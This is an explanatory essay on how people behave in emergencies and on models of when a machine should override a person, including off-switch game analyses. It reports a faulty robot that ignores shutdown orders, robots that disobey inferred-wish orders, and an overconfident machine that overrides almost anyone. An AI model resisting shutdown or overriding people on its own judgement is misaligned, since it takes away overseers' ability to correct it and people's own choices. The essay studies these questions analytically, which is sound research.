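# Panic, Overtrust and Machine Override: How AI and Robot Designs Model People in Emergencies

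## How people behave in disasters

Engineers are building more machines for emergencies, such as robots that lead people out of burning buildings, flight computers that take the controls from a pilot, and software that forecasts where smoke, radiation or a crowd will move. Every such design depends on some idea of how frightened people behave. Sociologists and psychologists have studied fires, bombings, floods and shipwrecks since the 1950s, and most of them reject the old and popular idea that people panic. Their evidence is more complicated than the slogan "people don't panic", however, and the complications matter when judging any particular machine. A designer who believes that people panic has a reason to let the machine take decisions away from them, mislead them for their own good, or keep bad news from them.

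### Terms

Mass panic is the supposed tendency of threatened crowds to lose reason and social restraint and act selfishly. This theory goes well beyond the observation that people in danger feel afraid or run. Panic flight, in which people flee a threat without regard for others, does happen, but rarely. Herding, a common assumption in crowd simulations, means copying other people's movements without judging for oneself.

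A machine overrides a person when it acts against, or without regard to, what that person has chosen or would choose. For example, a car overrides the driver if it brakes while they are pressing the accelerator. Manipulation formally leaves the choice with the person but steers it through deception, withheld information or pressure that bypasses their judgement. If a building's display hides an open exit so that people will use another, the designer has manipulated them, even if the other exit is better.

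Several more terms apply to guide robots, which point or lead people to an exit. Compliance means following a machine's instruction, whether or not the instruction is good. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than is justified by what the person could tell about its reliability. Someone who follows a robot into a dead end has complied with it, but has overtrusted it only if there was reason to doubt it beforehand. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. Trust calibration means adjusting a person's reliance on a machine to match its actual reliability. Designers who expect panic worry that people will ignore instructions, while those who expect overtrust worry that people will follow bad ones.

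### From self-centred flight to social ties

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as panic. CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations* gives several definitions. The sociologist Norris Johnson defines panic as selfish competition "uncontrolled by social and cultural constraints". Keating lists four elements: hope of escape as the means of escape dwindle, contagion, aggressive concern for one's own safety, and irrational responses. Anyone who requires all four will find very little panic, far less than a reporter who counts running and screaming.

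For the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant view came from Gustave Le Bon, who argued in his 1895 book on crowds that people in them lose individual judgement through suggestion and contagion. E. L. Quarantelli, the American sociologist who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, offered a more careful version in 1954. According to Aguirre's *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (2025), Quarantelli thought that a person in panic flight drops ordinary relationships and group habits and focuses only on escape. He called such flight nonsocial and non-rational, but he did not think it antisocial, and he already considered it rare and brief.

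*Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster* (Mawson, 2005) describes the "entrapment" theory of panic, which Quarantelli and others developed. Under this theory, a group will flee if its members believe that a major physical danger is present or imminent and that the escape routes are few or closing. Each belief is necessary, and together they are supposed to be sufficient. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) adds that flight must seem the only way to survive and that nobody is available to help. Panic also depends on some hope of escape. People in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine tend not to panic, because they see no way out.

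The theory was precise enough to test, and it failed. In 1951 Tyhurst reported that only 12 to 25 per cent of adults fled on learning that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent. Most of the others moved about aimlessly, which isn't evidence of rational behaviour either. Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* met both of the theory's conditions, since it described Martians closing in on the listeners and took the form of a news bulletin. Newspapers reported a mass exodus from New York. According to Mawson, the vast majority of those who believed the play and were frightened contacted relatives and friends instead of fleeing. He estimates that 28 per cent of the audience believed it, while *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) gives 12 per cent, so these figures deserve little weight. A Swedish team obtained more reliable figures after a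 fictitious broadcast about a radioactive leak, which the country's media said had caused widespread panic. About 1 per cent of the 1,089 respondents had done anything in response, and the team found nobody who had fled.

Quarantelli eventually abandoned the concept of panic. He told the sociologist Lee Clarke, as Clarke reports in *Panic* (2002), that he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it is one researcher's judgement of one centre's files. Clarke concedes that, without a full survey of disasters, nobody has statistical evidence that chaotic panic is rare.

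Jonathan Sime, a British environmental psychologist, studied the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, and found that people's attachments to others in the building strongly influenced which exit they chose. They looked for what was familiar and moved away as a group. Scientific American's *Crowd Control*, by the social psychologist Stephen Reicher, notes that many people at Summerland might have escaped if they had not kept pace with the slowest member of their family.

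Mawson turned this into a general model. He argues that people in danger typically seek out familiar people and places rather than fight or flee, even when that means staying in danger or walking towards it, and that separation from loved ones distresses them more than the physical threat does. He cites the bombing of London in the Second World War, when children who were with a parent showed no particular signs of distress even amid extreme violence, while serious disturbances occurred among those apart from their parents. Flight fits the model too, because people who flee usually head for someone or somewhere they know. If he is right, people who fit the 1954 description of self-centred flight are often trying to reach someone else.

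### Fires, bombs and the people inside

The classic case is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky. It met the textbook conditions for panic and is unusually well documented, with records that include 630 witness statements to the police. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff began telling them to leave. Most filed calmly towards two side exits. A handful tried the front entrance, ran into smoke and fire, and came back. As the smoke and flames reached the room, some people screamed, some pushed, and some jumped over tables. Aguirre puts the death toll at 164 patrons, and Clarke puts it at 165 people.

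Johnson studied the fire in detail and found that people kept to their ordinary roles despite the danger. Waiters looked after the guests at their own tables, customers let the elderly go first, and people helped one another up after falls even in the most urgent stage. Competition did increase as the exits closed off, roughly when the entrapment theory predicts, but far less than it predicts. Clarke judged that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

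Close ties could also put people in danger, however. Johnson and his colleague William Feinberg found a correlation of 0.79 between the size of a group at the club and the probability that its members died. Aguirre reports a similar correlation, 0.86, for the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, where thick, toxic smoke filled the building in under a minute and 100 of the 465 people inside died. When the fire started, most of the women were in front of the dance area waiting for the show, while the men from their groups stood at the bar on the opposite side. They set off to find each other through the smoke. Patrons who belonged to no group took some of the shortest paths to the exits and had the lowest death rates.

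At the Station, group size also correlated at 0.85 with the average distance between members, so the raw correlations cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of distance. Aguirre, Torres and colleagues (2011) ran a regression on the numbers of dead and injured in 179 groups. They found that the distance between members at the start, the number of intimate relationships in the group, its members' earlier visits to the club and the length of their route out all helped predict these numbers. Researchers still do not agree on why group size matters. Aguirre thinks members of larger groups probably search for one another first and so arrive at the back of the jam at the doors.

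The bodies from the Station fire provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. According to the Rhode Island chief medical officer at the fire, they showed no signs of blows or other violence. This is good evidence that people did not fight their way out, but weaker evidence that they did not push, because pushing need not leave such marks.

People also described their behaviour in two evacuations of the World Trade Center. Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) analysed a survey of 415 people who worked there during the bombing of February 1993. They found that a group's size and its members' existing relationships affected when they left, and that people who knew and cared for one another took the longest to start leaving. On 11 September 2001, almost everyone below the floors the aircraft hit survived. Survivors described going down the stairs in single file, without cutting in, and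 passing information and supplies along the line. On the 88th and 89th floors of the North Tower, an architect and a construction inspector cleared rubble and broke down doors, which let at least 50 people escape. Both men stayed to help others and died. But a construction worker on the 34th floor spoke of "a mass panic" in the stairwell. Clarke argues that survivors who talk this way are usually describing fear, not panicked behaviour. That is plausible given how many people described queues, but it is Clarke's interpretation and not the worker's.

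On 7 July 2005, four bombs on three underground trains and a bus in London killed 56 people, including the bombers, and injured more than 700. Survivors on the trains sat in the dark among the dead and dying, with few announcements and no idea when rescuers would come. Reicher, the psychologist John Drury and their colleagues gathered accounts from more than 140 people who were present, 90 of whom had been aboard the trains, and coded each account for helpful acts, such as sharing water or tying tourniquets, and selfish ones, such as elbowing others aside. Most interviewees described a sense of togetherness, which they contrasted with the unpleasantness of an ordinary commute. Friendship and family cannot account for this, because most of the passengers were strangers to one another.

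Drury explains this through shared identity. Passengers who normally think of the others in the carriage as "them" start to think of everyone there as "us" when they face a common threat. They then care what happens to strangers and expect help from them. In *Everyone for themselves*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) tested whether the pattern held elsewhere by comparing survivors' accounts from eleven other events, including the Hillsborough stadium crush, two sinking ships and a hotel fire. Independent judges coded the interviews. Survivors who spoke of a common fate were more likely to report a strong shared identity and to report that people helped one another.

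The same interviews supplied both the feeling of unity and the reports of help, and people who remember an event warmly may remember more of each, which weakens the evidence. A virtual-reality experiment by the same group avoids that problem. In a simulated fire at an underground station, participants could push others aside to get out faster, or stop to help and get out more slowly. Those who already shared an identity, such as fans of one football team, pushed less and helped more. Participants were in no danger, so the experiment supports the idea that shared identity makes people more likely to help, but doesn't show how strong the effect is in a real fire.

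### Where people did panic

When a bomb exploded at the Tower of London on 17 July 1974, the researcher D. D. Smith was in the room. Eighty people were there, in 21 groups of family, friends and acquaintances. Aguirre relates that Smith counted 20 people acting in panic, too large a share of the room to be marginal, and another 20 acting in a confused manner. He saw panic in six of the groups. Smith also saw restraint, as when groups signalled to their members to stop dashing for the door, and he concluded that a mixture of everyday and newly formed norms guided people's behaviour. He relied on his own judgement of what counted as panic. But he was a trained eyewitness, and almost no other study has one. Researchers who interview survivors later might never hear about the 20 people who panicked.

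False alarms provide the other awkward evidence. In November 2017 a scuffle on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus, in London, led to about 600 reports of gunshots to the police, and people ran through the shopping streets from Soho to Marble Arch. There was no gunman, but sixteen people needed medical attention. Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a Collective False Alarm*, interviewed 39 people who were there and found only sporadic cooperation, in the few places where people felt part of a group. There was much more solidarity on the bombed trains. Shared-identity theory allows for this difference, since people spread over a mile of streets have little common fate to recognise.

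Most of the people who ran had reasons. Britain had suffered five high-profile terrorist attacks that year, and interviewees took the terror on other people's faces, and then the armed police, as evidence of another. Several waited for more information before they moved. But people can still get hurt when a crowd has reasons to flee. In Turin in June 2017, people mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunfire and fled, and three died and more than a thousand were injured. The same team's earlier review of false alarms found reports of competitive behaviour, such as pushing and trampling, in many incidents, though fewer than half.

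Some writers have treated the crush at the Bethnal Green underground shelter in wartime London, in which 173 people died, as the true exception to the evidence against mass panic. In *The Role of Group Psychology in a Crowd Crush Disaster*, Barr, Drury and colleagues used 85 witness statements to build a different psychological account of it. They also object that the usual alternative explanations, mismanagement and physical layout, leave out psychology.

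Almost all of this research relies on survivors, so it lacks accounts from the people who died. At the Station, survivors said that they had not panicked but that the people around them had, and both claims are suspect. The Oxford Street interviews were held more than four years after the event, and for sound ethical reasons the researchers screened out volunteers with high scores for anxiety or depression, which may have excluded those who fared worst. Accounts can also overstate panic. Mawson points out that observers tend to call a flight "panic" afterwards, especially if many people died. One Oxford Street interviewee who had spoken of panic on people's faces explained that he meant they were moving urgently.

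Some people do panic in disasters, sometimes a sizeable minority of those closest to an explosion, and a sudden rush can kill. But researchers have repeatedly looked for whole crowds that stop reasoning and turn on each other, and have seldom found them. It is therefore defensible to design a machine to handle the few people who panic, but the literature does not support designing one that assumes everyone in the building will.

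### Delay, companions and familiar exits

People rarely panic in disasters. A more common failure is pre-evacuation delay, the time between a warning and the start of movement to safety. Reicher, Drury and Stott (2020), in *The truth about panic*, attribute deaths in disasters more to underreaction than to overreaction, and more to practical failures, such as blocked or locked exits, than to psychological ones. Psychologists often explain the delay by a "normalcy bias", a tendency to believe that nothing unusual is happening. A more charitable explanation is that people have learned from experience that they can safely finish an email before leaving, because fires are uncommon and most alarms are tests or mistakes.

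People also died at both nightclubs because they searched for companions. Such searches delay whole households in larger disasters too, since families tend to stay until everyone has assembled, and officials have great difficulty moving them earlier. People leaving a building look for what is familiar, as Sime found at Summerland, and often that is the door they came in by, even when a closer one is open. At the Station, some groups had members close to exits that went unused.

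Panic and delay call for opposite designs. Softening the alarm, speaking in code and releasing bad news slowly makes some sense if people are likely to panic, but if they are likely to wait, these measures take away minutes they need. Scientific American describes lack of information as the biggest single killer in emergencies, and recommends live announcements rather than sirens because an announcer can tell people what the danger is and where.

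Delay is also a better argument for machine intervention than panic, because people in smoke may not know that the corridor ahead is blocked. But this argument applies only when people lack such information. A mother who goes back for a child may know the risk and accept it. If she does, a system that classed her as irrational and shut the door would be treating a deliberate choice as an error.

### What officials and the public believe

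Research has pointed the same way for decades, and a 2013 survey helps show whether the people who manage emergencies have taken it in. *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom: 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards, 120 football stewards, 89 members of the public and 78 students. They rated statements about emergency crowds from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as the midpoint. Their average answers are below.

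| Statement | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Fear and rumour spread by contagion | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| The authorities are immune to panic | 4.65 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 4.56 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Crowds need coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
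| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| Experts alone should control the response | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |

Police officers and safety professionals were neutral on the claim that crowds panic, but they agreed with most of the ideas behind it, including that panic is contagious and that emotion overcomes reason. The police also agreed both that crowds exaggerate danger and that they underestimate it. The stewards, who would be nearest to the crowd in a stadium fire, believed in panic most strongly and were the most in favor of coercion. But all five groups also thought that survivors cooperate, and rejected the idea that they wait helplessly for rescue.

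Respondents' beliefs about crowds were correlated with how they wanted crowds managed. The belief that emergencies bring civil disorder accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in support for coercion. Belief in mass panic accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in support for restricting information, and it also predicted support for exclusive expert control. Respondents who thought crowds were orderly and cooperative tended to be less supportive of coercion and of restricting information.

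These associations are moderate, and Drury and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the measure of coercion. One of its two statements began "The tendency of crowds to panic means", so anyone who agreed with it had already half accepted the myth. On average, every group opposed restricting information. The survey only links one set of opinions to another, and case histories are needed to show whether officials such as police commanders act on those opinions in an emergency.

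People in charge have often withheld information from the public for fear of causing panic. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Clarke recounts, representatives of the power company failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". The US Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted information about preparing for chemical and biological attacks because it feared panic. Event stewards and building managers have announced fires in code, calling for "Inspector Sands", so that the public would not understand. Japanese officials held back radiation forecasts after the Fukushima accident of 2011, also to avoid panic.

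Lee Clarke and Caron Chess called this "elite panic", meaning officials' fear that the public will panic and the poor decisions that follow from it. Every group in the survey rated the authorities as less prone to panic than the crowd, which may help explain why elite panic persists. Talk of panic can also deflect blame after a disaster. When about 130 people died at a football stadium in Ghana in 2001, the word "stampede" drew attention away from the locked exits and from the police, who had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000. False reassurance also weakens later warnings. The US Army said that its programme for destroying old chemical weapons could not release any of the chemicals, but the programme later released mustard gas and sarin. Each time, the Army told people that there had been no danger. Clarke reports that many of them no longer trust the Army's promises and may not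 believe its staff when a release does put them at risk.

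## When a machine should override a person: a worked model

Crowds seldom panic, but people in danger make mistakes, and it can seem reasonable for a machine to overrule someone who is about to make a fatal one. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument precise while studying whether an AI system would let its owner switch it off. Their mathematics lets designers calculate how error-prone a person must be before a machine does better by ignoring her. The answer depends on how well the designer has estimated the person's judgement and the machine's.

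### The case for override

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action on a person's behalf. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to benefit her. She knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a set of probabilities for that value, which the literature calls its belief.

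Suppose she is perfectly rational, meaning she allows every action that benefits her and stops every action that harms her. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching off, however confident it is. If the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm her, waiting is strictly better, because a good action still happens and she stops a bad one.

This changes once she can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Write U for the action's worth and π(U) for the probability that the person lets it proceed. The robot's gain from waiting is

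Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the average over the robot's belief. The first term is what the robot can expect if it waits, and the second is the best it can do alone. If the belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply her approval rises with the action's worth, and C is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done. So the robot gains from waiting when it is very unsure and her answers track what is good for her, and loses when it is fairly sure and her answers are close to random. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to a person who might make a mistake.

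*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to a robot that receives many orders. The robot infers what the person wants from her orders, then does whatever best serves those wishes, even if she ordered something else. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. This best robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. The more error-prone she is, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although her errors also make it slower to learn what she wants.

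This is the strongest argument for override because it depends only on people making mistakes, which everyone does, and not on anyone panicking. But the proofs assume that the robot's probabilities are right. In the off-switch game, the robot also loses nothing by asking, and there is only one round.

### A fire door

Suppose a building's control system is deciding whether to close a fire door behind a woman who has just come out of a smoky corridor. If her whole family is out, closing the door is worth +10 to her, because it keeps smoke off the stairs. If one of them is still inside, closing it is worth −15. Leaving it open is worth 0. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the whole family being out and 0.3 to someone still being inside. The woman knows who is out, but she is frightened and may give the wrong answer.

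Closing the door without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. If the system asks, and she answers wrongly with probability e in either case, the average is

7(1 − e) − 4.5e = 7 − 11.5e

Override is therefore worthwhile only if e, the probability that she is wrong, is greater than 4.5/11.5, or about 0.39.

| How she answers | Value of asking her | Value of closing without asking |
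|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 7 | 2.5 |
| Wrong 10 per cent of the time | 5.85 | 2.5 |
| Wrong 39 per cent of the time | about 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong half the time | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Approves everything | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 2.5 |

A designer who thinks that frightened people answer at random will set e at 0.5, and the system will close the door without asking. If she would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the system has chosen an option worth 2.5 over one worth 5.85, a loss of 3.35. The opposite mistake, asking someone who answers at random in the belief that she is reliable, loses only 1.25. The sizes of these losses depend on the numbers chosen. But whatever the numbers, a system that underrates people and so never asks them will not collect the answers that would show its estimate of e was wrong.

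The threshold also depends on how confident the machine is. If the system puts the probability of the good case at 0.95 instead of 0.7, overriding her has the better expected outcome once she is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. An overconfident machine will therefore override almost anybody, including people its designers rated highly. Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

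### The person who approves everything

A single error rate doesn't distinguish a person who blocks good actions from one who approves bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the person a separate error rate for each and lets the robot's belief take any form, not only a bell curve. In the fire-door example, if she blocks a share g of good closings and approves a share b of bad ones, asking her is worth 7(1 − g) − 4.5b.

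Someone who approves everything has g = 0 and b = 1, so asking her is worth 2.5, the same as not asking. But she is wrong only 30 per cent of the time, below the threshold of 39 per cent, so a designer who knew only her overall error rate would value her oversight at 3.55 and think it worth having. Someone who errs only by refusing could block up to 64 per cent of good closings before overriding that person became the better choice.

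Enough people approve too readily for it to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of automation bias in fields from aviation to medical diagnosis, and in experiments people have followed emergency guide robots that had already performed badly. But even a careful person can approve a harmful action. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator cannot see from the floor. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30 per cent. Her expected value for the grab is therefore +49, so she would approve it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot makes the grab without asking,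 and the stack comes down.

Tong's remedy is to make the robot's question serve as a warning. If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the grab when it asks. This depends on the robot not asking about everything.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person approves proposals as a formality, the machine is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends recording how often reviewers reject proposals and how long they take. It also recommends slipping in faulty proposals, which are blocked before they can do harm, to see which reviewers notice. The share of these faulty proposals that reviewers approve is an estimate of b in the fire-door formula.

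### What the model leaves out

The off-switch game gives the same payoff whether the robot acts on its own or with the person's permission. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep this as a simplifying assumption, so the model gives no value to choosing for oneself apart from the results. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, treats authorship of a decision as separate from the accuracy of the beliefs behind it. In the fire-door example, if the woman values making the decision herself at v, the threshold rises to (4.5 + v)/11.5. With v at 1.25, the system should ask her even if she answers at random, but the model doesn't determine what v should be. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when such a system may resist a person's stated wishes and who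 has the standing to decide.

Time pressure makes asking less valuable, because people in a fire may not have time to answer. If waiting causes a loss of c, asking is worth 7 − 11.5e − c, and with an error rate of 10 per cent it is still the better choice unless c is more than 3.35. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave show that such losses add up when a robot has to ask many times, as when a household robot needs permission to pick up each mug. But in the model used by *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a task finishes when both the machine's work and the person's answer are complete, so a question asked early enough causes no delay. The control system could ask about the family while the smoke was still a floor away.

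Urgency doesn't always favour the machine, either. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested robot-handling tasks with time limits. At real-time speed, human operators scored 85.4 per cent and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero. When the experimenters counted only a hundredth of the agent's computing time, it scored 46.1 per cent, so slowness explains much of the gap. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed four small language models as robot controllers. The fastest typically took 1.26 seconds to handle a command, which is far too slow for a protective stop, and the paper recommends leaving such stops to simple on-board monitors. So a real emergency may justify an automatic brake without justifying a machine that reasons about what people want.

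The model's most serious omission is that the machine's own beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the control system is wrong about the corridor, and the true probability that everyone is out is 0.4. Closing the door without asking is then worth −5, while even asking someone who answers at random is worth −2.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more extreme case. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 depending on what the person wants. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot counts the loss of 50 as a large gain. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. The earlier theorems do not rule this out, because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct.

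Carey proposes a hard-wired stop that the robot obeys without calculating whether obedience is worthwhile. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average payoff of 0.9. Without the stop, she loses on average whatever she does. This approach fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the stop works. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

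The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that the best robot sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version is installed. Always asking is worth 1 on average, while running the older, less dangerous code without asking and asking only about the newer code is worth 1.75.

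The same can be true of a building whose sensors detect smoke that nobody on the stairs can see, but the system could also pass that information on. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, a rational person can make the decision with no loss. Passing on only part of it can even make the best machine defer to the person less often.

### Where the error rate comes from

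The calculations so far have taken the person's error rate as given, but a machine would have to infer it from what people do, and the same behaviour can fit very different explanations. The mother who goes back for her child is choosing well if she puts the child's safety first and badly if she puts her own first. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not settle such cases, so the machine needs some assumption about how people err before it can learn what they want.

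The usual assumption is "noisy rationality". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the probability that a person allows an action at

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where this e is the mathematical constant and β measures how noisy her choices are. Under this formula, people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a similar rule. They note that someone short of time may choose at random, but in their formula too, a large enough difference between the options makes the choice nearly certain. The panic theory says the opposite, that judgement fails when the danger is greatest. A designer could reply that fear raises β. In the fire-door example β would have to exceed about 27 before override paid, and at that point she would be blocking 41 per cent of good closings and approving 36 per cent of bad ones. Whether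 fear does that to people is a question for experiments, and the formula cannot answer it.

A machine that misjudges what kind of error a person is making can do more harm than the error itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a machine can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, provided it has the right model of the bias. In one of its examples, a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't show which one she wants, while an overoptimistic person heads for the one she wants. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small errors in a model of human behaviour can in the worst case produce arbitrarily large errors about what people want. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, errors about what people want grow only in proportion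 to errors in the model, so better models would help.

Milli and colleagues found a partial solution. If people are noisily rational, a robot that infers the wishes that best fit their orders will act the same way whatever value of β its designer chose. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how irrational people are, but the robot's model must include the things they might care about. In simulations, robots whose models left out things that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. An evacuation system whose model left out companions would have this fault, and would treat a search for a missing child as noise. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period of obedience, during which the robot checks whether its model can account for the orders it receives. If it can't, the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should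 for now "err on the side of obedience".

Later researchers have tried to replace the single noise setting with something closer to how people think. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explored learning people's biases from data. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for biases in what people attend to, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational choices as the result of imperfect memory. Both matter for evacuation because someone who has not noticed an exit, or has forgotten it, needs to be told about it rather than overruled. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns the human ratings used to train language models, argues that the noise setting should vary with each response, so that a machine can discount a biased answer without discounting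 the person's other answers.

According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the earlier work it reviews on uncertain and error-prone people also assumed that their way of choosing stays fixed. In a fire, it often changes. Someone who ignores the alarm may choose very differently a minute later, when she smells smoke, so an error rate measured before then would be a poor reason to overrule her.

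## The escape-panic model of crowds and how widely it is used

Engineers cannot put real crowds in danger to test exits, signs and evacuation plans, so they use simulated crowds. Many of these simulations are based on a model that the physicists Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek published in *Nature* in 2000. Their paper, *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, represents each person as a particle moved by physical and psychological forces, and uses a single number for how much that person is panicking. Much of what the model shows about crowding at a door does not depend on panic. Its main psychological claim is that people in danger copy their neighbours, but experiments support this only under certain conditions.

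### The forces on a simulated person

Helbing and a colleague, Molnár, first proposed this "social force" model in 1995 for ordinary pedestrians. Everyone in it wants to move at a certain speed in a certain direction. The gap between the velocity a person wants and the velocity she has produces a driving force,

m(v⁰e⁰ − v)/τ

where m is her mass, v⁰ the speed she wants, e⁰ the direction she wants to go, v her actual velocity, and τ the time she takes to adjust. Helbing and colleagues set m at 80 kilograms, to represent an average football fan, and τ at half a second. If such a person is standing still and wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second, she pushes forward with 80 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 240 newtons.

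A second force keeps people apart. Its strength is

A · exp[(r − d)/B]

where d is the distance between two people's centres and r is the sum of their radii, so that they touch when d equals r. With A at 2,000 newtons and B at 8 centimetres, the repulsion is about 4 newtons when there is half a metre between them, about 740 newtons at 8 centimetres, and 2,000 newtons at the moment of contact. This is one of the psychological forces, since it stands for people's wish to keep their distance. Walls repel people in the same way.

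When two bodies touch, two physical forces act on them. One resists compression, and the other is friction, which grows with how hard the bodies are pressed together and how fast they slide past each other. If they overlap by one centimetre and slide at one metre per second, the friction is 2,400 newtons, ten times the push of the person in the example above.

To see why hurrying matters, suppose people stand in single file behind someone who cannot move. Each adds her own push to the pressure at the front, and the front two people touch once the pushes add up to more than 2,000 newtons. The model's parameters give these figures:

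| Speed each person wants | Push per person | People needed behind the front person to press the front two together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second (normal) | 160 newtons | 13 |
| 1.5 metres per second (nervous) | 240 newtons | 9 |
| 5 metres per second (running) | 800 newtons | 3 |

Contact and friction begin with far fewer people when a crowd wants to run than when it wants to walk.

### Faster is slower

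Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a door one metre wide. The room emptied faster as the speed at which people wanted to move rose towards 1.5 metres per second, but more slowly above that speed. The researchers called this the "faster-is-slower effect". People pressed together at the door and formed an arch across it. Friction held the arch in place, and people got out in bursts when it broke. Above about 5 metres per second, the pressure injured some of the simulated people, who then became obstacles.

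The result does not depend on anyone being irrational or even afraid. It would also hold for shoppers at a sale if they pushed hard enough. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, point out that arches also form to some extent in laboratory experiments where people are simply asked to walk through a narrow gap, and that a jam builds up wherever people arrive faster than they can get through a passage.

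It is less certain that real crowds slow down in this way, because experiments have confirmed the effect in some cases and contradicted it in others. In one controlled experiment, participants left at a significantly higher rate when told to exit forcefully but without aggression than when they were calm and patient. Haghani and Ronchi suspect that people who push without aggression never reach the part of the curve where hurrying slows people down. This is hard to check because nobody can measure how fast a person stuck in a jam wants to move.

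Wang (2016), in *Understanding Social-Force Model in Psychological Principles of Collective Behavior*, thinks a realistic version of the escape-panic model has to include people falling over. In his simulations of a one-metre door, more people got through when they tolerated standing closer together. He argues that the flow drops sharply only if people push hard enough to knock someone down in the doorway.

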